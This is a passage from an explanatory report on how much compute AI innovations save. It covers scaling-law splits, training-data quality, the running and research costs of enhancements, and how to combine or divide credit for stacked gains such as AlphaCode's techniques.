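| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 139 billion | 18 | 7.8 |

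At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules lead to nearly the same model, so switching between them gains nothing. The gain grows with compute because the rules lead to increasingly different models.

These gains all measure compute saved, and the catch-up factor is larger. Under the 2020 rule, matching a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on the better split would take about 9.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the catch-up factor is 7, compared with 3.7 for compute saved. At 10²⁴ FLOP the catch-up factor is about 160, compared with 18, but a matching model built by the 2020 rule would have about 49 trillion parameters, so the figure has no practical meaning.

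The refitted constants cut the saving at 10²⁴ FLOP by more than half, although both sets of constants come from the same experiments. The formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another, which predicted the loss of training runs outside the fitted data more accurately in most of the paper's tests. When both formulas were fitted to the fullest set of runs, that advantage nearly disappeared for the predictions furthest from the fitted data. Nobody has recalculated the saving with the newer formula.

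### Whether developers followed the 2020 rule

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how most developers chose their split. Their calculation measures the distance between two published rules, and a real model could have been closer to the best split or further from it.

The published sizes of several large models suggest that the split used in practice was usually closer to the best one than the 2020 rule's split was. Under that rule, as Gundlach and colleagues write it, GPT-3's compute would have gone into a model of about 510 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. OpenAI instead trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The table below applies the same loss formula to sizes and token counts listed by Hoffmann and colleagues. MT-NLG is a 2022 model with 530 billion parameters.

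| Model | Tokens per parameter | Gain if it had followed the 2020 rule | Gain from its actual split | Same, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 11 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 13 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG | 0.5 | 17 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

For these models, a better split would have cut training compute by a factor of 1.6 to 6.3, far less than the rule implies. The lower half of that range is probably more accurate, because the refit was meant to correct errors in the original fitting procedure.

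The 2020 rule can be interpreted in different ways. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, they calculated that the older one called for 4.68 billion parameters, while the version used by Gundlach and colleagues gives 7.7 billion. Using the smaller figure reduces the gain at this budget from 1.8 to 1.3. In training, the model with 2.8 billion parameters still finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, which confirms the direction of the gain.

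Finding the better split took a lot of compute, although anyone can now use it without repeating the experiments. Ten runs at the largest of the nine fixed budgets would have used about 5 per cent as much compute as training Chinchilla, and the project included hundreds of other runs.

Many developers have since deliberately moved away from the compute-optimal split. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss within a fixed training budget. Training a smaller model on much more text gives up some of the training gain, but the model then uses less compute for each answer. For example, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training Chinchilla. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss as this smaller model with about half of that compute according to the original constants,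 or about a sixth according to the refitted ones.

### What counts as better data

The calculation for the split works because both models learn from the same kind of text. Developers have also changed the text itself, mainly by filtering it, mixing sources in different proportions and generating new text with other models.

Filtering removes text that is unlikely to help. Kaplan and colleagues used a simple filter that kept only web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, on the assumption that readers had found those links worthwhile. Developers of newer datasets start from a much larger share of the web and use a trained classifier to select pages. They might train the classifier to predict which pages will raise a model's scores.

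The mix of training data determines how often each source is used in training. For Chinchilla, DeepMind took 45 per cent of the training text from its own collection of web pages, 30 per cent from books, 4 per cent from computer code and 1 per cent from Wikipedia. The rest came from news and another web collection. Wikipedia is so small that this 1 per cent required 3.4 passes through it, while training used only about a fifth of the available news.

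Synthetic data is text written by a model, such as worked mathematics problems or questions with answers. Developers can use it to cover subjects that are rare on the web and to target particular skills. The programming puzzles that GPT-Neo and Codex generated for fine-tuning are a small example. Developers now also use synthetic text in the main training run.

### Why loss cannot compare datasets

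Loss measures how well a model predicts particular text, and some text is easier to predict. A model trained on a dataset full of repeated legal notices would reach a very low loss, because the next word is nearly always obvious, but it would be of little use. A model trained on difficult scientific papers might have a much higher loss despite having learned far more.

Testing both models on the same third text doesn't fully solve the problem, because if that text comes from news sites, the model trained on more news has an advantage, whether or not its training data was better in general. Gundlach and colleagues say they ran no experiments on data partly because loss depends on the dataset.

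Researchers therefore usually train the same kind of model on each dataset and compare benchmark scores. They then face the same difficulties in converting scores into compute, and the result depends on which benchmarks they choose.

### DataComp-LM and the GPT-2 replications

In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues (2024) compared new and older training datasets at scales from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues report that Li and colleagues claim a tenfold efficiency gain for their best dataset, and that most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

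The two figures are compatible, because the older datasets could be similar to each other and all much less efficient than the new one. The tenfold gain can't apply to every starting point, though. If it was measured against the weakest of a group that spans a factor of 3, the new dataset would be only about 3.3 times as efficient as the strongest. A developer who already had fairly good web data would then have gained much less than tenfold by switching.

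A second estimate comes from attempts to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained models of the same sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the number of tokens each version needed to reach the same accuracy on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. Gundlach is also the lead author of the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

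| Model | Original training | Training on FineWeb-Edu | Fewer tokens by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) | about 100 billion tokens | under 30 billion | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | about 100 billion tokens | under 10 billion | about 10 |

The models in each pair are the same size, so training on a third of the tokens takes a third of the compute. But better text accounts for only part of the saving. GPT-2's dataset contained only about 10 billion tokens, so OpenAI would have had to repeat it about ten times to reach 100 billion. The versions trained on FineWeb-Edu generally used each page once, and a model learns less from a page after it has been repeated several times.

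GPT-2 Small was also too small to make good use of so much text. At 100 billion tokens, it would have seen about 800 tokens per parameter, compared with about 67 for GPT-2 XL, and the last of those tokens probably improved it little. This helps explain why the apparent gain is larger for the smaller model. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount of data held fixed, would account for a 2x to 4x gain.

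The original token counts are also uncertain. OpenAI didn't publish how many passes it made over the training data, and other papers give 12, 20 or 100. The 100 billion token figure comes from Karpathy, and Gundlach thinks the estimate of ten passes could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If OpenAI made only a third as many passes, GPT-2 XL saw about 33 billion tokens and the gain for that model almost disappears. If it made three times as many, the gain is about 10. The replications are therefore weak evidence about the size of the gain, though they better support the claim that repeated text can be mistaken for bad text.

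### The case that data drives most progress

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of more compute and attributing the rest to algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the rest comes from better data, and that this part should have its own name.

His main example compares the open models Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. He considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, where such material appears only by chance.

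He also explains why this effect would be easy to miss. Developers have usually increased compute and improved their data at the same time. Nobody has released a model the size of GPT-4 trained on data of the quality used for GPT-3, so there is no example to show how much worse it would be, and people may credit scale for gains that came from better data.

The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 has the same weakness, because the larger dataset also meant more training compute. Post-training has also changed since Llama 2, and Beren Millidge himself counts reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a major algorithmic advance. He acknowledges that he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. But he proposes a suitable experiment, which is to train an old and a new type of model on both old and new data, with compute held fixed, and see which change matters more, and he would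 bet on the data.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published way of building and training a model, and one public dataset. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets started with OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-linked pages used for GPT-2, and ended with UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select pages.

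They trained models from scratch at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best split between model size and data, using loss only to compare models trained on the same dataset. They compared datasets by average score on OLMES, ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They measured the gain as the reduction in compute needed to match the older model's score.

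In this test at 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, about three times the gain of 3.7 from switching from the 2019 type of model to the 2025 type.

The gap between the two improvements is less clear when they are made together. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× per year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×. How much of the joint gain came from data therefore depends on which change is made first. If the data changes first, it contributes 12× and the newer model adds only about 1.25×. If the model changes first, it contributes 3.7× and the newer data adds about 4×. Better data contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more in the second.

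Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They base this on a grid of every combination of model and dataset, in which the sum of a model effect and a dataset effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in OLMES scores. But effects that add in OLMES points don't necessarily multiply when the gains are measured in compute. They also trained each combination only once, so chance differences between runs affect the result.

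### Whether the result holds for large models

Training GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments, and the balance between data and models could change in either direction at that scale.

Filtering may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so every useless page takes the place of something better. A large model can absorb much more text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Patel and Han consider this a serious problem for leading models, which they say developers train on up to 100 times more text than is compute-optimal.

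The estimated gain from better model designs is probably too low. Several of the changes between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 keep training stable in large models or make it practical to train across many chips. A model that trains for a few hours doesn't need these changes. Patel and Han argue that this work mattered mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable at all, which a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

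They also didn't test synthetic data, which is central to the argument about Qwen3. Most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a developer who keeps selecting from a fixed archive eventually runs out of the best pages. Their factor of 12 comes mainly from better selection, so it is of little use for estimating how much more developers can gain from text newly written by people or models.

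Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most progress in AI software might be due to better data. Patel and Han quote this in support, but Epoch AI presents it only as a possibility.

### Better data, or data closer to the test

A dataset can improve a benchmark score by containing more text like the benchmark. FineWeb-Edu, for instance, selects educational pages, and Gundlach points out that these may just be closer to what HellaSwag requires. The compute saving measured on HellaSwag would then be smaller or absent for other uses.

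In Patel and Han's experiments, the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, even though it is newer and far more varied. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code. They think it did worse because most of this material doesn't help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well do better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or law. Patel and Han expect that a different set of benchmarks would have produced very different multiples.

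Beren Millidge accepts much of this objection and makes it part of his argument. He defines high-quality data as data that matches the tasks people want models to do, and adds that, on a cynical view, those tasks are the tests. He thinks Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody measures or needs that knowledge.

This is a reasonable answer if the benchmark represents work that people want done. Training on more mathematics makes a model better at mathematics, and for mathematical work the compute saving is real. The answer is much less convincing if the model mainly learns the format of a test from the extra data. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions may score higher on OLMES without being any better at explaining a contract.

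Testing the same pair of datasets on several unrelated tasks, including some that were unpublished when the datasets were made, can at least partly separate the two kinds of improvement. Gundlach doubts that data explains most progress in general, but finds this more plausible for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where ordinary web pages contain little that would help.

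## Costs that the multiple leaves out

Compute-equivalent gain measures an innovation's benefit but not its cost. A longer prompt and a cleaner dataset can have the same gain, even though the prompt adds to the cost of every answer and the dataset does not. Whether an innovation is cheap depends on who is paying. Someone with a finished model cares about the cost of applying it, a company with millions of users about the cost of running it, and a laboratory looking for its next improvement about the cost of discovering it.

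### One-time compute

In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, adding an enhancement to a finished model typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. The largest share was about 10 per cent, for the extra training that turned PaLM into Minerva. Google ran 1,024 of its AI chips for 29 days, or about 710,000 chip-hours, compared with 7.4 million to train the largest PaLM model.

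Counting this compute, as with reasoning training, lowers Minerva's compute multiple on MMLU-STEM only from 5 to about 4.5. But a small share of a very large run can cost more than most people can afford. A tenth of the largest PaLM model's training compute is about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or four-fifths of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### Running costs and the break-even point

The compute needed to run the model varies much more. Fine-tuning on better data usually leaves the compute per answer unchanged, but the verifier for school mathematics problems multiplies it by about 200, because the model generates 100 solutions and the verifier checks them all.

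AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, relied even more heavily on repeated attempts. A version with about 300 million parameters that made a million attempts per problem outscored a 9-billion-parameter version that made a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues count the extra attempts as equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 100. But the small model's million attempts took about 33 times as much compute per problem as the large model's thousand. If each program is 300 tokens long, this extra compute cancels the saving in training compute after about 400,000 problems.

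The same calculation works for a prompt that makes a chatbot write longer answers. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) assumes that GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters and writes a 500-token answer, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer.

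Suppose that training a model took 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a prompt with a gain of 5 makes its answers ten times longer. The developer could instead get the same improvement by using five times as much training compute.

| | Extra one-time compute (FLOP) | Compute per answer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers from the prompt | 0 | 10 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fivefold training run | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The larger training run also raises the compute needed per answer, because a developer who splits the extra compute evenly between model size and data ends up with a model √5, or about 2.2, times as large. Using the prompt still takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more per answer than using the larger model. But the larger run takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP more to train, so the prompt uses less compute overall for up to about 50 billion answers.

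In general, for a gain G, a training run of C, a running cost of m times the original, and an original cost per answer of q:

break-even number of answers = (G − 1) × C / ((m − √G) × q)

If m is smaller than √G, the enhancement is cheaper however many answers the model gives.

According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that rate, it would take about three weeks to give the fifty billion answers needed for the larger training run to break even.

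Usage has probably grown since. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 1 billion in June 2026, up from about 700 million when people were sending 2.5 billion messages a day. OpenAI also found that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

If a researcher asks 10,000 questions, by contrast, the prompt adds 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the compute the larger training run would use.

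The next table applies the formula to several published gains, using the same training run and cost per answer. The gains come from different benchmarks and mostly from smaller models, so the results are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

| Technique | Gain | Running cost | Break-even (answers) | Days at 2.5 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, later models | 2 | 10× | 12 billion | 5 |
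| Verifier on GSM8K | 26 | 200× | 13 billion | 5 |
| Reasoning training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 20× to 60× | 53 to 16 billion | 21 to 6 |
| DeepMind's retrieval system, web text | 8 | under 1.1× | none | always cheaper |

### What moves the break-even point

The break-even point depends most on the length of the answers. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports on tests of 14 open models, in which reasoning models used an average of 543.5 tokens per question and standard models used 37.7, a ratio of about 14. But in an informal comparison by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini wrote only about 2.5 times as much as GPT-4o. If the prompt made answers 2.5 times as long instead of ten times as long, the break-even point would rise to about 1.5 trillion answers, or 20 months of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic.

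Training runs have also grown. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, while a chatbot's response still takes about 10¹⁴. A run ten times larger raises the break-even point tenfold, to about 200 days of mid-2025 traffic.

Counting operations understates how much chip time the prompt uses. According to Epoch AI, chips reach perhaps 10 per cent of their maximum speed when answering questions, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training. An operation used to answer a question therefore takes three to five times as much chip time as one used in training. Measured in chip time, the original break-even point falls from three weeks to between four and seven days.

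A developer can use the longer prompt only where it helps, but the larger model costs more for every request it answers, including simple ones. If fewer than about one answer in seven needs the longer prompt, the prompt is cheaper at any volume, unless the developer keeps the smaller model for simple requests.

### Gains that depend on a teacher

Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft fine-tuned on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning took only about 2.5 per cent of the compute used for Orca's original training. Generating the answers probably took little compute as well. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had 100 billion active parameters, producing 6 million examples of 1,000 tokens each would have added another 1.5 per cent of the original training compute.

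Training the teachers took most of the compute. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 250 times Orca's. A developer who can buy GPT-4's answers doesn't need to repeat that training, but it still counts toward any claim that the method produced Orca's abilities with little compute.

DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an earlier example. According to Epoch AI, it preserved 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. The apparent 33-fold saving leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Training both took 103 per cent of BERT's compute. The smaller model can still be worth making, because its fewer parameters make it cheaper to run.

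Imitation can't advance the frontier, because its gain shrinks as the student's ability approaches the teacher's. A model trained with the same compute and methods as GPT-4 would learn almost nothing from GPT-4's answers, so its gain would be close to 1, compared with 10 for Orca.

The limit applies only to plain imitation, not to methods that check the answers independently, as the Python interpreter did for GPT-Neo's puzzles.

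Distillation may also help produce a leading model without making it better than its teacher. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5. If so, o3's full cost includes the cost of training GPT-4.5.

### Compute spent on research

The multiple also leaves out the compute used to discover an innovation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated this compute for 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper.

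| Innovation | Year | Research compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer architecture | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeekMoE, which activates only some parameters for each token | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

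About half of the innovations took less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. All 36 together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. But Barnett found that, excluding the innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of the nine are more efficient ways to carry out the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. But a low operation count doesn't mean that anyone could have done the work, because some of the nine still required a large cluster. One method for dividing a model across many chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

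An innovation can save more compute in a single training run than the research behind it used. According to the estimates in the previous section, a better split between model size and data would have cut Gopher's training compute by a factor of 2 to 3.9. That would have saved between 2.5 × 10²³ and 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what Barnett estimates the Chinchilla experiments used. Barnett suggests comparing research compute with compute-equivalent gain for other innovations too.

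Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. Such tests can use more compute than the original research. The experiments that introduced fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation took 8.6 × 10²². Researchers could probably have made the same discoveries with less compute, so the totals are not a lower bound on what the discoveries required.

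Company accounts include more of this missing research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI started with press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, then doubled the research figure because it assumed OpenAI was spreading that cost over two years. The press reports were based on investor documents that relied partly on projections. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

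Those final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same calculation for two Chinese companies that had published their spending when they went public. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and research probably accounts for a smaller share of computing operations because chips often stand idle between experiments.

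If OpenAI had spent the whole $5 billion on final runs, it could have used about ten times as much compute. The other spending would therefore need to bring a roughly tenfold combined gain to be worthwhile for those models alone. OpenAI can reuse what it learns in later models, so the research may be worthwhile even if the immediate gain is smaller.

Competitors can benefit from an innovation without paying for the experiments that led to it. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

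### Labour and bought data

Davidson and colleagues left out labour, which matters most for process supervision. Its fine-tuning appears to use the least compute of any in their survey, at about 0.001 per cent of pre-training compute. But the verifier learned from 800,000 labels on individual steps of solutions. Even at five seconds per label, people would have needed about 1,100 hours to produce them.

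To compare labour with compute, one can put both in dollars. Denain and Wu use this conversion:

cost = FLOP / (maximum FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Fine-tuning the verifier would then cost less than $400, while 1,100 hours of labelling at an assumed $20 an hour would cost $22,000, almost 60 times as much. If each label took a minute instead of five seconds, the labelling would cost about $270,000. Even then, labelling for process supervision would cost less than 1 per cent as much as training GPT-4 at the same prices.

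Some of the data that companies now buy is expensive. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions. The costs include spending on environments for reinforcement learning, such as a simulated website or a software project in which a model practises tasks and a program checks the results.

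At the prices used above, $1 billion would pay for about five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company can use the same data for several models, so an estimate for one model should include only part of the data's cost. But an estimate that counts only the compute for reinforcement learning may miss the largest cost of the improvement.

### Which kind of cheap

Whether an innovation is cheap can be judged separately by the one-time compute needed to apply it, the cost of running it, and the research compute used to discover it. Teacher models and data can count towards the cost of either application or discovery. A developer who can download a labelled dataset or buy a stronger model's answers pays only to apply the innovation, while a developer who has to create the data or answers pays much more.

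| Innovation | To apply | To run | To discover or create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | almost nothing | up to 10× | no published estimate |
| Process-supervised verifier | about 0.001% of pre-training compute | no more than the older verifier, which costs 200× | 800,000 human labels, plus experiments |
| Orca | about 2.5% of pre-training compute, plus the teachers' answers | 1× | a teacher trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
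| Chinchilla split | nothing | about a quarter of Gopher's cost per token | about 10²³ FLOP |

A regulator who worries about someone adding a dangerous skill to a released model should look mainly at the cost of applying the enhancement, because a few thousand answers cost little to run even if each is 200 times as expensive as before. The cost of discovery matters more for predicting how quickly new enhancements will appear and whether limits on compute would slow them down.

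## Combining several gains

Many enhancements cost so little to apply that a developer can use several at once. Davidson and colleagues suspected that when techniques target the same task, their combined gain is usually well below the product of their separate gains, which would be 20 for gains of 4 and 5. They suspected this because multiplying many published gains soon gives an implausible total. They couldn't check it because they found too few papers that tested techniques both separately and together.

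### When gains multiply

Multiplying the gains is correct when each technique has the same effect as multiplying training compute by a fixed factor, whether or not the other is in use. Let P(C) be the score of a plain model trained with compute C. The first technique raises the score to P(4C). If the second still gives a factor of 5 on models that already use the first, the two together raise the score to P(20C). On a benchmark where scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, multiplying the factors is equivalent to adding the point gains, so techniques that add 8 and 10 points separately should add 18 together.

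When two techniques correct the same mistakes, their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 math problems wrong because of arithmetic errors. A calculator might correct all 20 and majority voting might correct 12 of them, but using both would still raise the score by only 20 points.

Some techniques produce a larger gain together than their separate gains would suggest. Writing 100 answers has a gain of about 1 without a way to choose between them, and so does adding a verifier when there is only one answer. Used together, they produced the gain of more than 26 on GSM8K.

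Multiplying the individual gains can also misstate the combined gain because a technique's benefit may change with scale. A model with the first technique performs like a plain model trained with more compute, and the second technique may give a larger or smaller gain at that level.

### A direct test on small Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues compared the product of the individual gains with the measured combined gain for changes to architecture and training. They started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older form. For each version, they tried several learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

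| Component | Older and newer form | Gain from this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step in each layer | GeLU, SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | sinusoidal, rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps internal values in a stable range | LayerNorm after each block, RMSNorm before it | 1.87 for the position, 1.09 for the type |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root, cosine | under 1.05 |

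If these gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all four older forms. The fitted curves described earlier showed a gain of only 1.33 times.

A second comparison started further back, with the LSTM, an architecture that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, gives a predicted factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

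Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9. Because these are so close, nearly all of the shortfall in the larger comparison comes from the same four components as the shortfall in the smaller one.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. The separate gains come from training runs at one model size, not from fitted curves. Using individual training curves, Gundlach and colleagues get 5.9 instead of 7.9, alongside the 2.7 already mentioned. That makes the step from the LSTM worth about 2.2, so the predicted total is 3.55 × 2.2, or 7.8. This is still higher than the measured 5.9, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7.

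### Dividing the credit

When gains don't multiply, there is no single correct answer to how much each technique contributed. Suppose techniques A and B each give a gain of 4 when used alone, and together they give a gain of 6. The log share in the table is the logarithm of the gain credited to a technique divided by the logarithm of the total gain, 6.

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Product | Log shares |
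|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each to the plain model | 4 | 4 | 16 | 77% and 77% |
| Remove each from the full system | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 23% and 23% |
| Add A, then B | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 77% and 23% |
| Average over both orders | 2.45 | 2.45 | 6 | 50% and 50% |
| Scale the separate log shares to 100% | 2.45 | 2.45 | 6 | 50% and 50% |

Adding each technique separately to the plain model counts the overlap twice. Removing each from the full system, which researchers call ablation, doesn't count the overlap at all. Without A, the system still has B's gain of 4, so A gets credit for only 6/4. Adding techniques in sequence accounts for the total gain but gives more credit to whichever comes first. InstructGPT's 30 × 130 comes from adding techniques in sequence, so its main weakness is extrapolation rather than double counting.

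Averaging over all the orders removes the bias from choosing one. A is worth 4 when it comes first and 1.5 when it comes second, and the geometric mean is √(4 × 1.5), or 2.45. Economists call this average, taken over the logarithms, the Shapley value. In Patel and Han's experiment with old and new data and models, the joint gain of 15 splits into a factor of 7.0 for better data and 2.15 for better models, which are 72 and 28 per cent of the gain on a log scale.

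Scaling the log shares takes fewer measurements, because it needs only the separate gains and the total. But it can give too little credit to a technique that doesn't overlap with any other. If we add a technique C that always multiplies efficiency by 4, the total becomes 24. Averaging over orders gives C its full 4 and leaves A and B with 2.45 each. Scaling gives all three 2.88, reducing C's share because A and B overlap. Gundlach and colleagues use scaling in their accounts. Applied to the four Transformer components, it reduces the gain for rotary encoding from 1.44 to 1.09.

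When techniques overlap, as in the toy case, removing them one at a time gives credits whose product is too small (2.25 instead of 6). Gundlach and colleagues removed components one at a time and got a product that was too large, so overlap can't be the cause and the components must depend on one another.

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run far worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, so judging engines by this swap would overrate the modern one. By the same reasoning, adding one modern component to an old Transformer would probably help less than its share of the 1.33. With prompts, tools and scaffolds, the more likely problem is that the gains overlap, so the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 doesn't show how far their combined gain falls short of the product of their individual gains.

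### AlphaCode's six techniques

DeepMind published a rare step-by-step record of stacked post-training enhancements in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). It began with a model of about 1 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on programming problems. The model writes many programs for each problem, a filter discards those that fail the example tests in the question, and the system submits up to ten of the rest. DeepMind then added six techniques in turn:

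- **Masked-word training** makes the model fill in hidden words as an extra exercise.
- **Tempering** changes how sharply the model concentrates its probabilities during training.
- **Tags and ratings** tell the model each problem's topic and difficulty.
- **Value conditioning** labels the training solutions as correct or incorrect.
- **GOLD** puts more weight on solutions the model already finds likely.
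- **Clustering** groups programs that behave alike on new test inputs and submits one from each of the largest groups.

The log shares below are based on the assumption that the solve rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Under that assumption, a technique's share of the points gained is also its share of the log gain.

| Technique added | Solved, 1,000 programs | Log share | Solved, 1 million programs | Log share |
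|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | | 19.6% | |
| Masked-word training | 6.6% | −2% | 20.7% | 13% |
| Tempering | 7.7% | 20% | 21.9% | 14% |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | −16% | 22.4% | 6% |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% | 69% | 23.2% | 9% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 33% | 24.2% | 11% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | −4% | 28.4% | 48% |

With 1,000 programs, three of the six techniques did not help. The small drops from masked-word training and clustering are within the margin of error, but the drop from tags and ratings probably isn't. All of the improvement came from value conditioning and GOLD.

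With a million programs, clustering contributes almost half. On average, about 0.6 per cent of this model's programs pass the example tests. That leaves about six out of 1,000, and the system may submit ten, so it can usually submit them all. Out of a million, thousands remain. Going from 1,000 to a million programs adds 11.8 points without clustering, and clustering alone takes away 0.2. Together they add 16.0 points, compared with the 11.6 expected from summing their separate effects.

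Davidson and colleagues estimate the combined gain in training compute by comparing a smaller model that uses all the enhancements with a larger one that uses none. With the enhancements and 1,000 programs per problem, a 300-million-parameter model solved 7.5 per cent of problems, while the plain 1-billion-parameter model solved 6.7 per cent. The larger model took about 6.5 times as much compute to train, so the combined gain is more than a factor of 6. A straight line fitted through the results of the two enhanced models gives a factor of about 9, an average factor of only 1.4 per technique.

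DeepMind tested the six techniques in only one order, and each technique's share of the gain depends on its position in that order. Averaging over all orders would require results for all 64 combinations of the techniques, but the table covers only seven.

### A forecast of the total over time

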